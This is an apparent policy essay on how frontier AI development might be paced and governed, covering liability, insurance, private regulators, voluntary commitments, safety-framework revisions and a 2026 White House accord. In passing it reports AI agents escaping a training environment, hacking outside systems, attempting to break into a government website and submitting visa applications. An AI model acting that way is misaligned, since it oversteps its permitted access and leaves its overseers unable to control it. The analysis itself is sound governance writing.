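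Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how large that loophole is. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading private models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, particularly once companies have a reason to put all their effort into what the cap doesn't measure.

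Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands. In *Racing to the Precipice*, such knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous. But teams in the model can't make agreements, and real developers can't keep an agreement to slow down unless they can check on each other. Publishing scores therefore risks making the race more dangerous in the hope that an agreement will follow.

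### Restraint by one company at a time

Developers have sometimes held back on their own, contrary to a strict reading of the racing argument. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The company says it also stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment.

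Anthropic made its own offer on 30 November. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that this waiting period could grow.

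The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation of models is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. If a dangerous level of capability were six generations away, as he supposes, the waits would add only 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a small first step and wants legislation that would impose speed limits on every frontier developer.

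So far, companies that slowed down on their own have mostly done so for weeks or months, often after an embarrassing failure. That is consistent with the model, in which a leader gives up part of its lead for safety, and it gives little reason to expect a company with a rival close behind to pause for long.

### Whether the calls to slow down are self-serving

Companies that ask for a slowdown may also be seeking protection from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that binds every company tends to preserve their existing ranking. Amodei's essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Trent goes further and treats Anthropic's talk of existential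 risk as marketing. OpenAI also had a motive. In September, it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so a pause may have been less costly than usual.

These motives are good reasons not to let the companies write the limits, but they don't show that the danger is invented. In the racing model, every team can gain from a limit that binds all of them, so a selfish company and a frightened one would ask for the same thing. It is more useful to ask what a company would give up under its own proposal and whether outsiders could check compliance. A six-week delay sets a developer back, and embedded evaluators might catch it cheating. A company that proposes an unspecified future limit gives up nothing yet. Marketing also doesn't easily explain why a researcher would resign.

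Amodei's proposals for legislation go against Anthropic's interests in at least one respect, because he says complying with a safety law should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

### Antitrust law

Even companies that want to slow down together may break the law by agreeing to do it. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared method for testing whether a model can hack looks like an ordinary technical standard, which courts usually allow, but a promise not to train a better model before next summer looks much more like a limit on output.

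Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. Developers who say they must coordinate because competition makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

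Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they agreed to slow AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Executives can praise each other's essays without agreeing to anything, and companies may lawfully copy one another. This distinction between agreeing and copying helps explain why Pachocki's plan has each laboratory adopt the limits individually.

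The September accord makes the companies' position less clear. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, one could read Trump's signature as a sign that federal enforcers would not act. Private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Developers already have two legally safe ways to slow down without one. Each can slow down alone, though in the racing model this puts it at a disadvantage, or they can jointly lobby Congress for a law that slows them all and then obey it. The legal risk is greatest for the arrangement the White House prefers, in which companies police each other without a statute. If Congress did grant an exemption wide enough to cover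 limits on training, someone would have to make sure the companies weren't discussing prices or salaries at the same meetings.

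## Liability, insurance and private regulators as substitutes

Developers that agree to police each other may break antitrust law, so the more detailed free-market proposals give the job to courts, insurers, auditors or government-licensed private regulators. Supporters call this private governance and offer it as a replacement for a government safety agency. Most of them accept that frontier developers need some kind of outside check.

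### Whether companies learn faster than legislatures

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* that companies can change their rules faster than governments can. He points out that Google can revise one of its own rules without the public comment period that a government agency has to hold. He also argues that companies have better data. Even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and it can measure how a new safeguard affects them. States often fail to check whether a law worked, and leave bad ones in force. Customers who dislike one company's rules can switch to another company, but a Texan affected by a California law can't vote against the Californians who wrote it.

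Companies learn quickly about faults that users meet every day. If a chatbot refuses too many harmless questions, its developer will know within hours. But developers get very little data on whether a safeguard against helping someone build a biological weapon works, because hardly anyone tries to build one, so a month without an attack doesn't show that the safeguard is working.

Frazier concedes that his argument depends on a market with plenty of competitors. He also admits that companies may keep their findings secret, especially if a safeguard works well but is bad for business. To address this, he proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company shares more information with the government in return for lighter penalties. That gives a public agency a role again, because it has to receive the information and decide which penalties to waive.

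### What lawsuits reach

People harmed by AI in the United States can already sue, which is a form of private governance. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a product liability case, the victim has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but for some defects doesn't have to prove carelessness. A judge and jury evaluate the evidence, usually years after the product's release, and if the victim wins, the developer or its insurer pays. This process doesn't require officials to predict harms, and it lets the victim's lawyers demand internal documents that the company would not otherwise publish.

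The suits against OpenAI show where liability works. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. By October 2026 the company faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Florida sued in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

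Courts can handle lawsuits that blame a chatbot for a suicide, because the victims are identifiable, the chat logs record what the model wrote, the product is on sale and the defendant has money. The families may still lose, since it is hard to prove what caused a suicide. But a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, though bad publicity may have mattered as much as the legal threat.

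A large cyberattack would be much harder to litigate. If criminals use an open-weight model to shut down a chain of hospitals, the patients may never learn who attacked or which model was used. Even if they do, the developer can blame the criminals or the hospitals' old software. If the attack instead costs ten million people $20 each, few of them will hire a lawyer, although a class action might help. If the damage is enormous, the victims cannot collect more than the developer and its insurers have. And a near miss leaves no injured party who could sue, as when OpenAI's agents tried and failed to break into a government website.

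Dean Ball objects to liability for different reasons. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes and defrauds people, but opposes making it pay for what customers do with the model. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the telephone company, he argues, and AI will be as basic to the economy as telephones are. He also argues that juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived, and that lawyers would go after the richest company in the chain rather than the most careless. Only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

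The point about money is strong, but the telephone comparison is weaker. A telephone company doesn't listen to calls, whereas a developer that keeps its weights private can monitor requests and train its model to refuse some of them. The comparison fits open-weight models better, because their developers can't see what users do. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection from lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in America. They are therefore a precedent for accepting regulation in exchange for the protection, but not for avoiding both regulation and lawsuits.

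### What insurers cover

Insurance could get developers checked before they cause harm. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect developers, and to charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that an insured company has less to fear from an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when the inspections outweigh the moral hazard. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

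Most ordinary AI losses are currently insured. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reports that brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the problems seen by late 2025, such as invented facts and copyright claims. A policy for technology errors might pay if an AI agent writes faulty code, and a general liability policy might pay if AI in a machine injures someone. Very few policies mentioned AI, so insurers could dispute these claims, though courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers had also begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was introducing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

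Existing insurance policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from AI. He estimates that one company can assemble at most about $20 billion in commercial cover.

That ceiling matters a great deal in the earlier example of a developer worth $200 billion and a safety measure that halves the 1% yearly chance of a $2 trillion accident. With $20 billion of insurance, the developer and its insurer have $220 billion to lose between them, so the measure is worth

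0.005 × $220 billion = $1.1 billion a year

to them, compared with $1 billion to the developer alone. The measure costs $3 billion, so they still won't take it.

Insurance does far more to encourage safety at a small developer that risks a smaller accident. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Without insurance, halving that chance is worth only $5 million a year to the firm. If the law makes it buy full cover at a price that matches the risk, halving the chance cuts its premium from $200 million to $100 million. Few start-ups could pay either premium, so some would leave the market. Whether that is a good result depends on how accurately the insurer has estimated the risk, and no insurer has a record of past AI catastrophes to work from.

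Trout agrees that insurers would do little to change how much the largest developers have at stake. He expects them to help more with overconfidence, and with safety research that no single company wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too. Since developers are unlikely to buy catastrophic cover voluntarily, he wants a law that requires a few major ones to buy it. They would use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

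Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a model and proposes that a frontier developer alone should be liable for an AI catastrophe, up to a limit, whether or not it was careless. The Price-Anderson Act has limited the liability of American nuclear operators since 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the act caps what victims can collect at the insurance available to the industry, even though an accident can do more harm than that. A government would have to impose Trout's scheme and either pay for any damage above the limit or leave it uncompensated. Trout's paper describes liability and compulsory insurance as "not a substitute for regulation".

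### Regulatory markets

Insurers care about safety only as far as they might have to pay, but a private regulator could have a public goal. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the goals of regulation and let licensed companies and non-profits compete to achieve them. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder whom David Sacks accused of fear-mongering.

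For self-driving cars, it would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. Private regulators get a licence by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every car company must hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The government tracks the accident rate of each regulator's clients and suspends the licences of those that do badly.

The companies pay the private regulators, which compete on price and convenience but are not supposed to compete on safety, because all of them must meet the government's target. Hadfield and Clark hope this market will attract investors and engineers to build better testing tools, which they think public agencies are bad at building. Elected governments would still make the choices about values, which Hadfield and Clark don't want to leave to engineers on industry committees.

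In Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models, a licensed private regulator would test whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Unlike accidents, catastrophes of this kind have no yearly rate to track, so the required outcome is a judgement that the testing "warrants high confidence" in the model's safety. A government panel of experts would decide what that means and revise it as they learned more. The panel would need to understand the tests about as well as the testers do, but the proposal starts from the premise that governments lack this expertise. Hadfield and Clark concede that the state would still need its own technical staff and a robust budget.

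They also warn that two or three companies are too few to support a competitive market of regulators. The United States has about five leading frontier developers. A private regulator with one of them as a client would lose much of its income if that client left, so it would have a strong reason not to fail the client's model. Licences in several countries would bring the regulator more clients, but not many more frontier developers.

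### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball borrows much of this design but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that joined one would submit to yearly audits, and in return could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its private regulator withdrew the developer's certificate. It could still face claims over its own use of a model and under other laws, such as consumer protection.

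His most original idea is meant to stop developers from picking the most lenient regulator. If a private regulator ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. But the threat might not be believable. If one body had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate for the same reasons they hesitate to let a large bank fail.

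The exchange also works only if developers fear being sued. Courts have not settled when a developer is liable for a customer's misuse. If they decide that it seldom is, developers will see little reason to accept careful audits in return for protection from lawsuits. Private certification of this kind therefore depends on strong liability law and doesn't replace it.

Under Ball's proposal, victims would give up more than developers would. The vaccine scheme he cites pays injured people from a fund, but his outline has no fund, so someone hurt by a criminal using a certified model could sue only the criminal. Lawyers would also fight over what counts as misuse. In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI blamed their son's death partly on his own "misuse" of ChatGPT. Ball's proposal protects developers from liability for harm done by others, and a court would have to decide whether that protection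 covered a case like this.

### What happened to the idea in California

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill, the state attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This defence was broader than the one in Ball's plan because it wasn't limited to misuse and protected businesses that used the model as well as its developer.

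The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave the example of a company that puts its cars on the road despite noticing serious faults in their certified self-driving system. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis also warned of a "race to the bottom", since certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was then a fellow there. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else write the conditions, though it doesn't refute the argument for certification.

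In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the protection with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later rewrite removed the presumption too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

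The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but the fees can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. If someone sues, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit might help a developer in front of a jury, but a developer that expects a bad result has reason not to request an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

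Legislators elsewhere have moved towards compulsory audits. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The bill passed the legislature in May with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would have required the federal government to license verifiers and large developers to hire one twice a year. Congress has not passed it or its successor, the FRONTIER Act. California had not enacted a compulsory AI audit by July. An early version of SB 53 included one, but the final law did not, and several other bills that would require audits were still before the legislature. Industry groups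 objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors.

### Precedents for private regulation

Private bodies have checked dangerous products for more than a century, with very different results.

| Checker | Who paid | Who lost if the checks were poor | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories, from 1894 | Fire insurers, later mainly manufacturers | Insurers and the public | Wrote product testing into building and workplace rules |
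| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | Nuclear plant operators | Every operator, and the public | Licensed every plant and could close it |
| Credit-rating agencies before 2008 | Issuers of the securities | Investors, then taxpayers | Relied on the ratings but barely supervised them |
| Boeing staff who certified the 737 MAX | Boeing | Passengers, airlines and Boeing | Delegated the work and oversaw it poorly |

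Underwriters Laboratories began by testing electrical equipment for fire insurers, who lost money whenever a faulty product burned down a building. Its engineers could set fire to a sample, and they soon learned from insurance claims whether they had missed something. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had less feedback because serious accidents are rare. Plant operators set it up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when they saw that one badly run plant could turn the country against all of them. Its inspectors visit and grade each plant and share reports of near misses with the others. Good grades help lower a plant's insurance costs.

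The rating agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of mortgage securities that later collapsed. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Hadfield and Clark attribute these failures to the agencies' legal protection from liability and the lack of formal government oversight. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, whose oversight Hadfield and Clark call "grossly underfunded and inadequate". Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

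All four checkers took money from the companies they checked, so who pays the checker, which reformers often concentrate on, doesn't distinguish these cases. Whether a company could get an easier verdict mattered more. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another, and Boeing's managers had power over the careers of the people who checked its aircraft. A nuclear operator had only one institute to deal with, and the other operators wanted that institute to be strict.

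This is a problem for proposals that rely on competition between private regulators. Competition is safe if the government can quickly measure which regulators do good work, as it could if their job were to prevent car accidents. Tests for catastrophic AI risk are more like mortgage ratings, whose quality became clear only years later. For frontier models, a single inspectorate with pooled funding looks safer than several that depend on their clients for income. Anthropic has suggested pooled or government funding for evaluators. The threat in Ball's proposal to punish all of a regulator's clients together would also give developers some of the interest that nuclear operators have in each other's safety.

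Frontier developers share a reputation, and Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to hurt the whole industry. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could share their safety methods without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and each has a reason to hide its near misses from the others.

Even the nuclear institute needed government enforcement. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The company replaced its leaders only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been asleep in the control room. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord will also need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. Underwriters Laboratories depended less on government,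 because insurers could refuse to cover a building with untested wiring. AI insurers could put the same pressure on developers only if developers had to buy cover, and no American law requires that.

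## What companies have done with voluntary commitments

No federal law requires American AI developers to insure against a catastrophe or hire an auditor, so the public mostly has to rely on the companies' promises. Companies have been making these safety promises since 2023, long enough to check whether they have kept some of them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first set of promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to have testers attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate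 change and cancer.

The promises had gaps from the start. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, limits promises about particular models to those more powerful than the company's best so far. A company could therefore publish the weights of a slightly weaker model without breaking these promises, even if the model was very useful to criminals. When the first seven companies signed, the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

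Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded exactly as in the original text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

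The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year later than most.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged about 40%. Membership may help, since the Forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents. Companies also earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, though this explains only about a tenth of the gap.

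Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, though some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own and so have few weights to protect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, but each met only two of the three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

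Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they had good reason to do anyway because it helps sell the models.

### What public evidence can and cannot show

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A developer may protect its weights well but not say how, since a detailed description could help a thief. That risk doesn't fully justify publishing nothing, though, because at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators.

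A positive score doesn't prove good conduct either. The researchers gave credit for documents that described a suitable step, even if the company's other actions undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also don't measure what the promises changed, because companies were red-teaming their models before July 2023 and the study had no comparison group of similar companies that hadn't signed. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check in which MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and the results were similar, with more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information. This check also relied on the companies' own accounts.

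The study is therefore better evidence about what companies disclose than about what they do. One of the clearest broken promises of the period came to light only through insiders. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The following May, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with it, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

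Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and include a way for the public to check them. For example, six months after signing, companies could publish a report on what they have done to keep each promise.

### How the safety frameworks have changed

Some developers made much more specific promises in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in roughly the same way. If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, the company must add stronger safeguards before releasing the model, and in some cases before training it further.

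At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also agreed, as a last resort, not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. The three companies have since revised their frameworks several times.

| Date | Change | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind says its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Conditional on rivals |
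| April 2025 | OpenAI stops treating persuasion as one of the dangerous abilities it tracks | Weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Conditional on rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its security to stop theft by insiders who can already reach systems that handle the weights | Weaker |
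| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and expands its treatment of models that might resist human control | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its firm promise to pause if its safety measures fall behind | Weaker, and conditional on rivals |
| February 2026 | Anthropic promises regular risk reports, with outside review of some | Stronger |

The largest change was to the commitment in Anthropic's 2023 policy to stop training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The 2026 policy still provides for a delay, but mainly if Anthropic believes that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also said that test results often left it unclear how dangerous a model was, that governments had been slow to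 act, and that no company could achieve the strictest security on its own.

These are serious reasons, and they closely match the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a team that takes precautions alone may lose to a less careful one. But they also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Its first policy already allowed for an emergency in which a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. Under the newer version, an ordinary competitive market is enough to make the promise to delay much weaker.

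OpenAI's clause on rivals has more conditions. Before relaxing a requirement, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the relaxation publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. However, OpenAI makes all these judgements itself. If several developers adopt clauses like this, one careless release could give all of them grounds to lower their standards.

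OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list, so two leading developers had reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether a similar danger belonged in a safety framework. Anthropic's change on insiders is harder to defend because the company made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the security standard in question.

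Promises that a company can realistically keep have some merit. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause sounded stronger than regular risk reports do, but METR could examine the August 2026 report and publish detailed criticism of it. Developers have also acted on their frameworks when doing so put them at some disadvantage. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

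Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish any safety documentation for it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul, while Google said it was keeping them. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for such documents, so each side could defend its reading.

In December 2025, a panel of independent experts graded eight AI developers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. The institute is not neutral, and the grades predate Anthropic's change of February 2026, so they are out of date for all three companies.

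### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump told federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Dario Amodei for Anthropic, along with the heads of Google, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

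Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links those disclosures to the accord's wording on models that hack. Public opinion also added pressure. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

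The central part of the accord is four layers of controls and audits. The table also includes the deadlines that the companies accepted in December.

| Layer | What each company should do | What the signatories left open | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from entering outside systems in unintended ways | How much danger is too much | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
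| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies and what they may see or publish | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | Who counts as independent | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

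The wording is weak, since the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The article is by a former negotiator of security agreements over foreign investment, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He found the word "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly on safety standards.

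webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord's closing lines, which say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. This is a real commitment, but in September it had no date, no named auditor and no penalty.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Asked about misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Breaking a public promise can count as deception, so the commission is the obvious agency to give a voluntary commitment some legal force. It would struggle to prove a case based on words like "believe" and "should", but could much more easily prove that a company missed a deadline for hiring an auditor.

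An internal safety team is only useful if executives listen to it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI already had people who could see the problem, but nothing in the accord would have let them delay the tests.

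The board committee has a similar weakness at some companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, including any on a committee that opposes him.

None of the four layers covers protecting model weights, the commitment on which companies scored worst in Wang and colleagues' study. The auditors report to the company and its board and have no duty to publish, so the public still can't check compliance. The safety frameworks describe abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, but the accord never requires a company to hold back a model. Companies and officials had addressed pre-release government review in a separate voluntary framework in August, which Nolan (2026) covers in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

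Supporters of self-regulation still had reasons to welcome the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Even the Council on Foreign Relations critic thinks the accord contains promising ideas, though he doubts that companies will act on them. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start".

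### What has followed the accord

Trump appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or failure to correct problems.

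At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and assigned one member to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The reporting system would fill an important gap in the accord, but a company that did not report a failure would face no stated penalty.

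Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulatory body, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It can fine and expel its members, but it has that power because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have much less control over them.

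On 3 December the six companies met the task force and agreed to the deadlines in the table. This was progress, since anyone can now check whether a company has named an auditor. But the order of the deadlines is odd. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check, and it writes those standards itself. The commitment on the board committee is also weaker. Companies "will aim to have" it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

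### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

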